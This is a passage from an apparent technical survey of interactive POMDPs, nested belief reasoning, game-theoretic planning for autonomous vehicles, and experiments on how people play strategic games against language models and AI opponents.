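In the two-player version, each player also hears a creak on the left, a creak on the right or silence after each move, which suggests that the other player opened the left door, opened the right door or listened, respectively. This observation matches the other player's action 90% of the time, and each of the two wrong observations occurs 5% of the time.

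Agent i starts with no idea where the tiger is and knows that j has no idea either, so b_j is 0.5. Agent i listens and hears a growl on the left and no creak. Solving j's problem at a belief of 0.5 shows that j will certainly listen, so the tiger stays where it is. Agent j will have heard a growl on the left or right, which moves its belief that the tiger is on the left to 0.85 or 0.15. If the tiger is on the left, j hears it there 85% of the time, so "tiger on the left, j at 0.85" has a probability of 0.5 × 0.85, or 0.425. Agent i's observation has a probability of 0.85 × 0.9, or 0.765, if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 × 0.9, or 0.135, if it is on the right.

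| Tiger | j's belief that it is on the left | Predicted probability | Probability of i's observation | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.85 | 0.425 | 0.765 | 0.7225 |
| Left | 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.765 | 0.1275 |
| Right | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.0225 |
| Right | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.135 | 0.1275 |

Agent i now puts the tiger on the left with probability 0.85, as it would if it were alone. It also believes with probability 0.745 that j leans left, up from 0.5 before it heard the growl. Agent i can update this belief without any signal from j, because the growl is evidence about the tiger's position, which is in turn evidence about what j heard.

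The silence added no information here, since i already knew that j would listen. It is informative when i is unsure what j believes. Suppose i considers every value of b_j equally likely, and j opens a door only when it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. Then i expects j to open each door with probability 0.1 and listen with probability 0.8. The noise figures above come from these probabilities. Silence raises the probability that j listened to 98.6%, while a creak lowers it to about 30%. After a creak the tiger has probably moved, so earlier growls are little evidence of where it is now. J has lost its information too and will probably listen for a while. In the three-step plan that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi computed, an agent that starts out fairly confident and then hears a creak will open a door after two growls from the other side, even if it first thought the tiger was behind the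 door it opens.

They compared this planner with a POMDP planner that treats j as noise. With one step to go, the two do equally well. With two steps, the I-POMDP planner does better because it accounts for j also running out of moves and changing its behaviour accordingly. With three steps, it also benefits from tracking j's belief. At one point it can assign probability 0.966 to j listening, while the noise model still assigns 0.8. The benefit is indirect, because j affects i's payoff in this game only by moving the tiger.

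### What the solution guarantees

An I-POMDP agent chooses its action as a POMDP agent does, by maximising the reward it expects now plus the discounted value of the belief it expects to have next:

U(b_i) = max over a_i of [ER(b_i, a_i) + γ Σ Pr(o_i | a_i, b_i) U(b_i')]

ER is the expected immediate reward, averaged over j's predicted actions, and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future rewards. Value iteration starts from a guess at U and applies the equation repeatedly. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proved that for finitely nested I-POMDPs, as for POMDPs, this converges to a single solution, and each application multiplies the error by at most γ. With γ at 0.9, the error at least halves every seven rounds. As in a POMDP, U is a surface made of flat pieces, so a program can store it as a list of plans and their values.

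The result is a best response to i's own beliefs and need not be part of a Nash equilibrium. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi gave up equilibrium deliberately, partly because an equilibrium strategy gives no guidance against someone who isn't playing one. An I-POMDP robot doesn't have to choose among the merging game's three equilibria, since its beliefs about the driver already determine *p*. But two I-POMDP agents with mistaken beliefs about each other can collide. Their play approaches a subjective equilibrium if their initial beliefs are compatible with the truth in a certain technical sense, but such beliefs are hard to construct.

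The true opponent may not be among the models i considers. Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero, so i will never discover an opponent it left out, however long they play. A level-l agent necessarily leaves out intentional opponents at its own level and above, which is one way a deeper reasoner can mislead a shallower one. Adding levels lets the agent model more opponents, but it still leaves out those at its new level and above. An agent that could model every opponent would have to model opponents that fully model it, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare the resulting impossibility to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem.

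Hoang and Low (2013), in *Interactive POMDP Lite*, show that a wrong assumption about what an opponent can observe can greatly reduce a player's score. Their level-1 I-POMDP player assumed that its opponent, like itself, had only a noisy view of the game. In a zero-sum game, it averaged 13.3 points when this assumption was correct, but -37.9 when the opponent could see the state exactly.

### Why the cost grows

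Nesting multiplies the number of planning problems. If agent i considers M models at each level, solving a level-l I-POMDP requires solving on the order of M^l POMDPs, or about a thousand for ten models at each of three levels. Each POMDP is also hard to solve. Planning over a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-hard, so no efficient algorithm is known, and planning over an unlimited future is undecidable.

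Each step added to the planning horizon multiplies the number of beliefs that agent i might come to hold. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014, first published in 2009) point out in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* that each combination of an action and an observation leads to a new belief. The two-player tiger problem has three actions and six observations, which gives 18 possible beliefs at the second step, 324 at the third and 104,976 at the fifth.

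The number of models of j also grows, because each observation j might make can produce a different belief. In the worked update, one belief of j's became two. Hoang and Low's game had only ten physical states, but a planner had to consider 66,110 interactive states to look two steps ahead and 1,587,010 to look three steps ahead.

Beliefs become harder to represent from level 2 upward. A level-1 belief can be a curve over the probabilities j might assign to the tiger being on the left. A level-2 belief is then a distribution over such curves, which can have any shape and need any number of parameters. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz conclude that no general finite description covers all these curves, so a modeller has to restrict them in advance.

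### Approximations and how far they reached

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz's interactive particle filter approximates the full belief with a sample of particles. Each particle is one guess at the interactive state, such as "tiger on the left, j's belief at 0.5". For each particle, the program solves j's model, draws an action for j and then the next physical state, and makes a copy for each observation j might have made, with j's belief updated to match. It weights the copies by the probabilities of both agents' observations, then draws a new sample of the original size. When j's belief is itself nested, the filter runs another filter inside each particle. The sampled belief approaches the exact one as the number of particles grows.

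This made updates much faster, but the time they took still rose steeply with the level of nesting. A level-1 update in the tiger problem with 1,000 particles took a third of a second on a PC of the time, compared with 85 seconds for a method that divided the beliefs into a fine grid. A level-2 update with 1,000 particles at each level took nearly 12 minutes, about 2,000 times as long as the level-1 update. The filter also does not reduce the computation added by a longer planning horizon, so Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz used a second shortcut and planned only for a sample of the observations that i might receive. They tested both shortcuts on a problem in which a drone searches a three-by-three grid for a person who may try to evade it.

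Point-based methods instead reduce the number of plans by computing good actions for a limited set of beliefs rather than for every possible one. The interactive version starts from a finite list of beliefs that j might initially hold and tracks every later belief that could follow from them. The list has to include j's true initial belief, which i seldom knows, and the set of later beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon. Sonu and Doshi, in *Generalized and Bounded Policy Iteration for Finitely-Nested Interactive POMDPs*, instead represent a plan as a small state machine and improve it while keeping the number of states fixed.

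Hoang and Low simplify the model of the opponent by assuming that j sees the whole state and thinks that i does too. This makes j's problem a Markov decision process (MDP), which is a POMDP without the hidden state. In their nested MDP, a level-0 agent responds to random play, and each higher level responds to a mixture of the lower levels, as in the cognitive hierarchy. The computation needed to solve it grows only in proportion to the nesting depth and the planning horizon. Their method, I-POMDP Lite, solves j's problem once, records what j would do in each state, and gives those predictions to an ordinary POMDP planner for i.

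| Method | Problem | Physical states | Steps planned ahead | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive particle filter | Tiger | 2 | 4 | 19 minutes |
| The same, with sampled observations | Tiger | 2 | 7 | 12 minutes |
| The same, with sampled observations | Drone search | 36 | 4 | 2 hours |
| Interactive point-based method | Hoang and Low's small game | 10 | 2 | 3 minutes |
| I-POMDP Lite | Hoang and Low's large game | 100 | 100 | 6.5 hours |

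All of these planners modelled an opponent that did not model them. They ran on different machines, so their times are only roughly comparable. The point-based method ran out of memory when planning three steps ahead in the ten-state game.

I-POMDP Lite also played better. In the ten-state game it averaged 24.7 points against the opponent that sees everything, which is the kind of opponent it assumes. Against the opponent with a noisy view it averaged 17.4, while the point-based I-POMDP player scored 13.3 despite having the right model of that opponent. Hoang and Low attribute this partly to I-POMDP Lite's longer planning horizon. The horizon can't be the whole explanation, because I-POMDP Lite still scored 15.2 when looking just one step ahead. They also argue that an opponent with fairly good sensors behaves much like one that sees everything, and they prove that the loss from a wrong prediction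 is at most proportional to the size of the error.

I-POMDP Lite assumes that the other agent is never ignorant or mistaken about the state, so it cannot represent a driver who hasn't noticed the robot. It suits games in which both sides observe the state well and the main uncertainty is about strategy. When an AI interacts with people, however, false and missing beliefs are often the reason to model beliefs in the first place.

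All these methods also need someone to supply the candidate models. In *Learning Others' Intentional Models in Multi-Agent Settings Using Interactive POMDPs*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2018) used sampling to learn them from play, including the other agent's beliefs, reasoning level, reward function and understanding of how the world works. They report accurate models and better results than with subintentional ones. Their tests were again the tiger and drone problems, and in the reviews published by NeurIPS (2018), one reviewer called the results "rather inconclusive" and complained of missing baselines. In *IPOMDP-Net*, Han and Gmytrasiewicz (2019) built the planning procedure into a neural network, which outperformed a model-free network and transferred better to larger, unseen environments.

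Methods that plan by simulating many possible futures can avoid much of the belief calculation in a POMDP. *Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (2015) applies one of these methods to an I-POMDP and explains that it avoids less of this calculation there, because each simulated future contains a partner who learns, and the program has to work out what that partner would come to believe.

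### Adding messages

In the original framework, agents affect each other's beliefs only through physical events. *Optimal Sequential Planning for Communicative Actions* (Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari, 2019) adds communication. Sending a message is an action for the speaker and an observation for the listener. A message states probabilities for some of the things the speaker has beliefs about, which may include other agents' beliefs. An agent can also stay silent. In the belief update, Pr(a_j | θ_j) becomes Pr(m_j, a_j | θ_j), the probability that an agent with j's beliefs and goals would send message m_j and take action a_j.

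That term measures sincerity. The listener works out what j would gain by sending each message instead of assuming that j tells the truth. Gmytrasiewicz and Adhikari offer the quantal response formula from the previous section as one way to turn those gains into probabilities.

Suppose i has no idea where the tiger is, and j has heard one growl and reports that the tiger is on the left. If i is sure that j is sincere, its belief that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.85, as if it had heard the growl itself. If i thinks there is a 20% chance that j reports the opposite of what it heard, its belief rises only to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 0.71. If i thinks lies and truthful reports are equally likely, its belief stays at 0.5.

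*How to Do Things with Words* (Gmytrasiewicz, 2020) gives the example of a friend who says it is 45 degrees outside when you expected about 60. He may have checked the weather for the wrong city or be playing a prank, and seeing him put on shorts would help you decide which. The recursion must also stop in this setting, and at the bottom level listeners take messages literally. *Bayesian Learning for literal POMDP in Communicative IPOMDPs* (Adhikari and Gmytrasiewicz, 2023) lets that bottom-level agent learn how messages are distributed, and approximates the update with particles on small benchmark problems.

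### Use with language models

Agents built on language models face the same kind of problem, but many never compute a belief. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes such agents as POMDPs and notes that a common design appends every past action and observation to the model's input. Any beliefs the agent has about the world or other agents then stay implicit in how the model processes that record.

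*AutoToM* (2025) represents beliefs explicitly and takes its nested states directly from the I-POMDP. Its level-1 state consists of the physical state, the other agent's belief and the other agent's goal, and higher levels add further nesting. The system uses a language model to help infer which beliefs and goals best explain what someone did or said, and it can answer questions such as what one character thinks another believes. It performs the inference part of an I-POMDP but does not search for i's own best action.

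*BeliefNest* (2025) stores nested beliefs as simulators inside simulators, using the video game Minecraft. One simulator holds the world as an agent believes it to be, and another inside it holds the world as that agent thinks a second agent sees it. Each simulator can generate a prompt, so a language model can choose actions from a particular agent's point of view.

Planning to change a belief is harder than inferring one. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), language models had to give characters particular beliefs solely by sending them to different rooms, which controlled what each one saw. The original I-POMDP also lets an agent change another's beliefs only through what the other observes. The best models could plan this way, and they succeeded more often when the belief they had to produce was true.

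## Planning a move by predicting the other side's reply

An I-POMDP planner tracks everything the driver might believe and updates all of it after every observation. A car that replans ten times a second rarely has time for that, so planners for interactive driving usually make a single assumption about what the driver believes about the car and predict her reply from it. Four such assumptions are common, and in the merging game they can lead to different moves.

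Below, x is the current positions and speeds of both cars, u_R and u_H are the actions of the robot and the human over the next few seconds, and R_R and R_H are the rewards they collect. As before, *p* is the robot's probability that the driver will yield, and *q* is her probability that the robot will merge.

### Four assumptions about the driver

The simplest planner forecasts the human's actions and then treats the forecast as fixed:

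u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, û_H)

The forecast û_H stays the same whatever the robot plans, so the human in this model ignores the robot's move. He, Dong and Li (2025), in *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model*, call this approach "predict then plan" and point out that it takes little computation but leaves out the human's reaction. In the merging game, the forecast is *p*, and the robot merges if *p* is above 0.84.

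Such a forecast can be self-confirming. Suppose a fleet's robots have always waited at the ramp. Drivers who expect this hold their speed, so the estimate of *p* from the log is zero and the robots keep waiting, even if all of those drivers would have yielded to a merging car. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) connects fixed forecasts with the "frozen robot" problem, in which a robot in dense traffic finds no safe path and stops.

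A Stackelberg planner assumes instead that the human sees the robot's action and best-responds to it:

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)), where u_H*(u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

If the robot merges, the driver gets 1 by yielding and -20 by holding, so she yields and the robot gets 4. If the robot waits, she holds and the robot gets 1, so it merges. The robot doesn't need to estimate *q*, which is 1 if it merges and 0 if it waits. If the driver leads instead, she holds and the robot waits. Each side does better as leader, so each has a reason to try to go first.

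Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner on this assumption, using a reward function for the human that they inferred from how people drive. It improves the robot's trajectory step by step, following the gradient

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R)

The first term is the direct effect of changing the robot's plan. The second is the indirect effect through the human, which is the change in her best reply multiplied by what that change is worth to the robot. A car that predicts first and then plans uses only the first term. The car that used both merged in front of people to make them slow down and backed up slightly at an intersection to get them to go first, although nobody had programmed those behaviors.

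The approach relies heavily on the human noticing what the robot does. Suppose a fraction *r* of drivers see the robot merging and yield, while the rest hold whatever it does. Merging has an expected value of 4*r* - 20(1 - *r*), and waiting is worth 1 because every driver holds when the robot waits. The robot should therefore merge only if *r* is above 0.875.

Under a Nash planner, neither side sees the other's move first, but each correctly expects it:

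u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*) and u_H* = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R*, u_H)

All three equilibria of the merging game satisfy both conditions, so the planner needs another rule to choose one. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, Kataria, Yan and Liu (2026) choose the pair of accelerations that minimises the sum of the two cars' individual costs and a shared collision cost, counted once. When one car changes its action, this sum changes by exactly as much as that car's own cost. At the minimum, neither car can lower its cost by changing its action alone, so the pair is an equilibrium. It may still be a poor one, as in their simulation, where two cars that started from rest in symmetrical positions both yielded and left the right of way unsettled.

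Iterated best response searches for an equilibrium by updating one side at a time. The program starts with a guess at one side's action, finds the other side's best response, then finds the first side's best response to that, and stops when neither action changes. The first guess determines who goes first, because the robot merges if the driver is assumed to yield and waits if she is assumed to hold, and in both cases her best response is to keep doing the same. If the program updates both sides at once, it may never stop. Starting from "merge and hold", for example, it switches to "wait and yield" and then back again.

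Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fast and Scalable Game-Theoretic Trajectory Planning with Intentional Uncertainties* that many game-based planners compute one equilibrium and assume that everyone will follow it. This assumption fails when the driver expects a different equilibrium.

The level-k planner stops after a fixed number of steps:

u_R(k) = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H(k-1)) and u_H(k) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R(k-1), u_H)

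This is iterated best response with both sides updating at once, starting from the level-0 anchor and stopping after k rounds. With a random anchor, the choices again alternate between levels. At odd levels the robot waits and the driver yields, and at even levels the robot merges and the driver holds.

| Planner | What the human believes about the robot | Her *q* | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
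| Predict-then-plan | Nothing that depends on its plan | Not modelled | Merges if the forecast *p* is above 0.84 |
| Stackelberg, robot leading | She sees its move | 1 if it merges, 0 if it waits | Merges |
| Nash | She correctly expects its strategy | 1, 0 or 0.125 | Merges, waits or randomises, depending on the equilibrium |
| Level-k | It reasons one step less than she does | 0.5 at her level 1, then 0 and 1 by turns | Waits at odd levels, merges at even levels |

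### The right depth depends on the driver

When a level-k robot meets a level-k driver, the outcome depends only on whether each one's level is odd or even. In each pair of payoffs below, the robot's comes first.

| | Driver at an odd level | Driver at an even level |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot at an odd level** | Both slow down (0, 0) | She goes first (1, 3) |
| **Robot at an even level** | The robot goes first (4, 1) | They crash (-20, -20) |

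Against a level-2 driver, a level-1 robot does as well as a level-3 robot, and a level-4 robot crashes. Against a level-1 driver, moving the robot from level 2 to level 3 lowers its score by 4 points. The robot needs the right depth relative to the driver, and one level deeper than hers is always enough, because the robot is then best-responding to what she will do. If it doesn't know her level, it should merge only when it is more than 84% sure that her level is odd.

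These are one-shot results, but a real planner recalculates as the cars move. When Kataria and colleagues made both simulated cars Stackelberg leaders, one of them yielded anyway. Their model also penalizes a leader for predicted collisions, and that penalty can outweigh the advantage of going first. Replanning gives mismatched cars a chance to recover if they detect the conflict early enough.

### Inferring the driver's role

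One way to avoid a mismatch is to give both drivers the same rule. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2019) makes the car nearer the intersection the leader if the difference in distance is large enough for drivers to notice. Otherwise, priority goes to the car coming from the right, and then to a car going straight over one that is turning. Two cars can never both be leaders under this rule, but they can both be followers, in which case both drive cautiously. In the merging game, that mistake is far less harmful than both cars acting as leaders.

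People don't always keep to such rules, so other planners estimate the driver's role from her behaviour. He and colleagues use a leader-follower model in which the follower doesn't wait to see the leader's move. The follower chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad, and the leader chooses the best response to that action. In the merging game, a follower robot waits and a follower driver yields, because the worst outcome is then 0 rather than -20. A leader robot merges and a leader driver holds, so they crash if both are leaders. Followers therefore act like level-1 players and leaders like level-2 players.

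The robot predicts what the driver would do in each role and updates its belief about her role by Bayes' rule. For each role, the probability of a movement follows a bell curve centred on the prediction. Suppose a follower would slow by 1 metre per second over the next half-second and a leader would not slow at all, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres per second. The robot starts at 50-50 and sees the driver slow by 0.8 metres per second. This is 3.3 times as likely if she is a follower, so the probability that she is one rises to 0.77. The robot waits because this is below the merging threshold of 0.84. A second identical movement raises the probability to 0.92, and the robot merges. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) applies the same kind of estimate to merging onto a highway.

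He and colleagues also let the driver change her role in response to the robot. She watches the robot for a short time, judges whether it is leading or following, and tends to take the other role. The robot averages over her possible roles before and after this point, which gives four branches, and picks the trajectory with the best expected reward, subject to a limit on the risk of collision. If the robot presses ahead early, it can look like a leader, which makes her more likely to follow. The planner uses a second-order belief, an estimate of which role the driver thinks the robot has. But it resets that estimate to 50-50 every time it replans, which discards what the robot's earlier moves have led her to believe.

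Huang and colleagues consider several possible types of driver, such as aggressive and conservative ones, and choose the plan that does best on average across them. These types work like Harsanyi's, and the method also needs his condition that everyone shares the same probabilities over types. Huang and colleagues justify this by assuming that everyone has watched the same traffic and drawn similar conclusions from it.

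### Moves made to gain information

A robot that only watches may never see the behaviour that would tell it what it needs to know. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, plan moves that draw out a revealing reaction. The hidden variable φ is whether the driver is attentive or distracted. After each human action the robot updates its belief b:

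b'(φ) ∝ b(φ) P(u_H | x, u_R, φ)

The probability of an action comes from the quantal response formula, using that type of driver's rewards. The robot then maximises

H(b) - H(b') + λ r_goal

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a 50-50 belief and 0 for certainty. The first two terms reward the robot for becoming more certain of the driver's type. The last term rewards ordinary good driving, including avoiding collisions, and λ sets its weight.

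Suppose the robot on the ramp assigns equal probability to the driver being attentive or distracted. If it keeps a steady course, each type slows down 10% of the time, so it learns nothing about which type she is. If it edges towards her lane, 80% of attentive drivers slow down, but still 10% of distracted ones. When she slows, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.89, and when she doesn't, it falls to 0.18. On average, edging over reduces the robot's uncertainty about her type from 1 bit to 0.6.

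The value of that information depends on what the robot can do with it. Suppose attentive drivers yield to a merging robot and distracted drivers always hold. If the robot thinks the driver is equally likely to be either, it waits and gets 1 point. If it edges over and sees her slow, the probability that she is attentive rises just above the merging threshold of 0.875, and merging has an expected payoff of 1.33. She slows 45% of the time, so edging over raises the robot's expected payoff from 1 to 1.15. A full POMDP planner would edge over only if the move itself lowered its expected payoff by less than 0.15 points. Under the entropy formula, the robot gains 0.4 bits whether or not the driver's response changes its next move, and Sadigh and colleagues chose λ by experiment. They say that their method gives better estimates of the driver's state, but do not claim that it solves the whole planning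 problem better.

The formula produced three kinds of probe in their driving simulator. The car nudged into a neighbouring lane, braked in front of the driver behind it, or inched into an intersection. When the driver's response suggested distraction, the car moved back into its own lane, braked less, or backed out of the intersection to make room.

To predict a reply, this model's planner assumes that the human already knows the robot's plan, as a Stackelberg follower would. It represents a distracted driver as one whose reward function puts less weight on avoiding collisions, so the modeled driver sees the robot coming but cares less about hitting it. A real distracted driver may not have seen the robot at all. Both drivers may react alike to a nudge, but a horn would help only with the one who hasn't seen the robot. Sadigh and colleagues also assume that the driver's type stays fixed,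 and they note that probing might itself turn a defensive driver into an aggressive one.

Another weakness of rewarding certainty is that a robot can be certain and wrong. If its belief flips from 90% attentive to 90% distracted, the entropy does not change, so the robot gets no reward for discovering its error. In *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023), the robot instead chooses the move it expects to shift its current belief furthest, measured by the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0.53 bits for this flip. In the paper's example, a fast driver is stuck behind the robot. A robot that only watches wrongly concludes that she wants to drive at its speed. By varying its speed, the robot can find out how fast she wants to go.

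### A long game and a short one

Planners like the original one by Sadigh and colleagues assume that a human driver will choose her best response to the robot's whole future trajectory. Fisac and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because she can see what the robot is doing now but not what it plans to do three seconds from now. A robot with this model may cut in because it predicts that she will already have made room.

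Fisac and colleagues split the problem into two layers. The strategic layer looks five seconds ahead in ten steps, using a crude description of the road that consists of the gap between the cars, their relative speed and their positions across the lanes. At each step the robot acts, and the human sees that action and responds. Both then choose afresh at the next step, so she never needs to know the robot's later moves. Game theorists call this a feedback Stackelberg game. The program solves it backwards from the last step. For each state s and robot action a_R, it computes

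P(a_H | s, a_R) ∝ exp(Q_H(s, a_R, a_H))

Q_R(s, a_R) = Σ P(a_H | s, a_R) [r_R(s, a_R, a_H) + V_R(s')]

Q_H is the value of each reply to the human, r_R is the robot's reward for this step, and V_R(s') is the value of the next state to the robot, which the program has already computed. The program then sets the value of s to the robot's highest Q_R. The human again follows the quantal response formula. The most detailed version has about 227,000 states. The program solves it in advance and stores the values in a table.

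The tactical layer plans the next half-second with a realistic model of how the car moves. It maximises the rewards over that half-second plus the strategic value of the state in which it ends:

r_R(now) + ... + r_R(0.5 s later) + V_R(final state)

Suppose staying in lane earns 5 over the half-second and leads to a state worth 20, while moving over earns 4 and leads to a state worth 30. The tactical layer moves over because the total is 34 rather than 25, although it doesn't model the later events that make the second state worth more.

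In a simulation of overtaking, the car first closed in behind the human, because the strategic values gave her a reason to change lanes. If she stayed in her lane, the car changed lanes and passed her. When the program assumed that she chose more erratically, merging in front of her became riskier, so the car stayed behind her.

Planning further ahead does not by itself produce this behaviour. Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner's horizon to two seconds and started it from several different trajectories, and it still failed to overtake. Behind a driver who kept a constant slow speed, it braked hard to avoid hitting her while still predicting that she would accelerate out of its way. When they added the influence term from the gradient above to the tactical layer of their own planner, the car moved over too early in a difficult merge, before it had passed the human, and hit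 her. Their final design leaves the term out and uses iterated best response for the half-second plan. The human in these tests was a simple simulated driver, so the results show more about how the planners differ than about how people would respond.

### Iterated best response over learned forecasts

Modern forecasting networks predict traffic well, but planners mostly use their predictions to discard unsafe plans. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use these predictions as the starting point of a game. Their method, Bayesian iterative best response (BIBeR), begins with a fixed set of four-second candidate trajectories for every vehicle. A forecasting network supplies five for each surrounding vehicle, with probabilities, and a rule-based planner supplies 128 for the robot. BIBeR changes only the weights on these trajectories.

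In each round the vehicles take turns, the robot first. A candidate scores well if it makes progress, is comfortable, and keeps clear of the others' candidates, especially those with high weights. BIBeR then multiplies its weight by an exponential of the score:

new weight = old weight × exp(c × score)

The next vehicle responds to the new weights. After ten rounds, the robot takes its best-scoring trajectory under the final weights.

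The merging game shows how this can reverse a decision. In this example, each side has two candidates, the scores are the payoffs divided by ten, and c is 1. The robot starts at 50-50 and the forecast puts *p* at 0.6. In the first round, merging scores worse than waiting, so its probability falls to 0.35. This is still well above the driver's threshold of 0.125, so *p* rises to 0.72. By the end of the third round, *p* has passed 0.84 and the probability of merging begins to recover. After ten rounds, *p* is above 0.99 and the robot merges with probability 0.67, whereas a predict-then-plan robot with the same forecast would have waited.

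The driver's probability of yielding rose only because the program assumed that she took the possible merge into account. A real driver who had not considered it would hold her speed. The factor c guards against this error. For each surrounding vehicle, BIBeR compares its recent movements with two predictions, the network's original one and the one BIBeR reached by playing the game. It then uses Bayes' rule to compute c, the probability that the game's prediction is the better one. If the driver keeps ignoring the robot, c falls towards zero and her weights barely change. In the example, *p* then stays near 0.6 and the robot waits, as it would under predict-then-plan.

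Distelzweig and colleagues use a network that forecasts each vehicle independently of the others. A joint forecast already fixes who will yield to whom, so it leaves BIBeR little chance of finding a better outcome for the robot, even though it seems better suited to a game.

### Level-k inside a world model

BIBeR needs someone to specify how drivers value progress, comfort and distance. *ReWAM* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead learns drivers' responses from recorded driving. It starts from a world action model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop and generates the robot's actions from the same internal representation. ReWAM treats other drivers as players who respond to the robot and to each other, whereas such models usually treat them as part of the background.

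A video network takes four recent camera frames and a navigation instruction and produces a representation W of the coming scene. Two further networks generate actions, one for the robot and one that serves up to ten other road users nearby. Both draw on W, so their predictions describe the same scene. At level k, participant i's action τ_i is a sample from

q(τ_i | W, s_i, Z(k-1))

Here s_i is the participant's current state, and Z(k-1) compactly encodes what all the other participants planned at the previous level. All participants update at the same time and then pass their new plans up to the next level. Each participant generates an action instead of solving for a best response, because solving would be too slow with many vehicles.

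For training, Ma and colleagues assume that the people in the recordings were best-responding to one another. The networks learn to reproduce what each person did, given the scene and the others' plans. No one has to specify a reward, but the networks can only learn responses that occur in the recordings.

In the merging game, each level from 2 upwards reverses the choice of the level below, whereas ReWAM trains every level towards the same recorded actions. If the recording shows one car merging and the other yielding, levels 1, 2 and 3 are all trained towards that outcome, each with a better estimate of the others' plans than the level below had. A higher level in ReWAM is therefore a further round of refinement rather than a more sophisticated type of driver. This should prevent the flipping between levels, but it also means that ReWAM's level does not measure how deeply the driver in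 the next lane is reasoning. The training assumes a Nash equilibrium, since it treats each recorded driver as best-responding to what the others actually did.

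## What people believe about an AI, and how it can act to be understood

The planners in the previous section all assume that the driver holds certain beliefs about the robot. Experiments have found that people sometimes hold different beliefs, and that even when they hold the assumed ones, they sometimes act differently than expected because they treat a machine differently from a person.

### Guessing against language models

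Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 university students play the two-thirds guessing game in groups of three. Each student played several versions against other students, and later played against ChatGPT and Claude. The instructions named both and described them as advanced language models. The closest guess won £3, ties split the prize, and nobody saw results until the end.

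The mean guess was 29 against other students and 23 against the models. Half the students guessed lower against the models, by 18.2 points on average. About 38% guessed higher, by 7.3 points on average, and the rest did not change. The six-point drop in the mean therefore describes very few individual students. Much of the shift came from students who chose zero, the Nash equilibrium. Three students chose it against other students, and 11 chose it against the models. Without the zeros, the means were 30.5 against students and 27.2 against the models.

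Six of those 11 students wrote that the models would be able to reason their way to zero. Four expected the models to cooperate, with everyone choosing zero and sharing the prize, which is strange because the prize is £3 however the players behave. About 36% of the students who had shown strong strategic reasoning in other tasks chose zero against the models, compared with 10% of the rest. The evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.066), and the paper gives the size of the stronger group as 12 in one place and 17 in another.

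Every student played against the models after playing against people, so some may have understood the game better by then. In one session, the version used for the comparison was the first game the students played. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left that session out, the gap between the means fell to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically significant. Students still chose zero three times as often against the models (16.7%) as against people (5.6%), though this difference was only marginally significant.

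The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50. If a student guesses x, the target is

T = 2/3 × (100 + x)/3 = (200 + 2x)/9

A student who guesses below 50 wins if T is below the midpoint between x and 50, (x + 50)/2. This is true whenever x is above -10, so every guess from 0 to 49 wins outright. A student who chose zero was 22.2 points from the target, while the models were 27.8 points from it, so overestimating the models did not make these students lose.

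It would have lowered their payoff in a game where the prize shrank with distance from the target, because a guess of 29 would have been a third of a point off and a guess of zero 22 points off. In the 11-20 game, a student who expects a model to request 17 will request 16. If the model actually requests 20, she receives 16 when she could have had 39 by requesting 19. On the ramp, a driver who wrongly expects the robot to wait will hold her speed and crash into it.

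Both models are long out of date, and a student who expects a 2026 model to reason its way to zero may well be right.

### What a label does

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated the effect of an opponent's description from the effect of its play. They had 1,395 people play 30 rounds of a live two-bidder auction against either another person or an AI. Both bidders paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the 100-point prize, so a bidder who had fallen behind often had reason to keep raising. Participants read true descriptions of their opponents. Some read that they faced "an opponent", while others read that it was, or might be, a human, "an AI", an AI trained to imitate humans, or an AI trained to play optimally.

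Mentioning a human raised the median price by 6.7 points and mentioning an optimising machine lowered it by 8.8, with the actual opponent held constant. The plain "AI" label and the imitation label had no detectable effect. A planner therefore has to account for which kind of machine people think they are facing, not just whether they think it is a machine. Even this may not capture the whole effect, because most participants guessed that they had faced an AI. The mention of a human thus seems to have changed bids without convincing people that their opponent was one.

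### Exploiting a cooperative machine

People might cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to be selfish. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested this on online workers in nine experiments, most of them one-shot games. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each or 100 for herself and nothing for the first player. The AI cooperated as often as people had in the same role.

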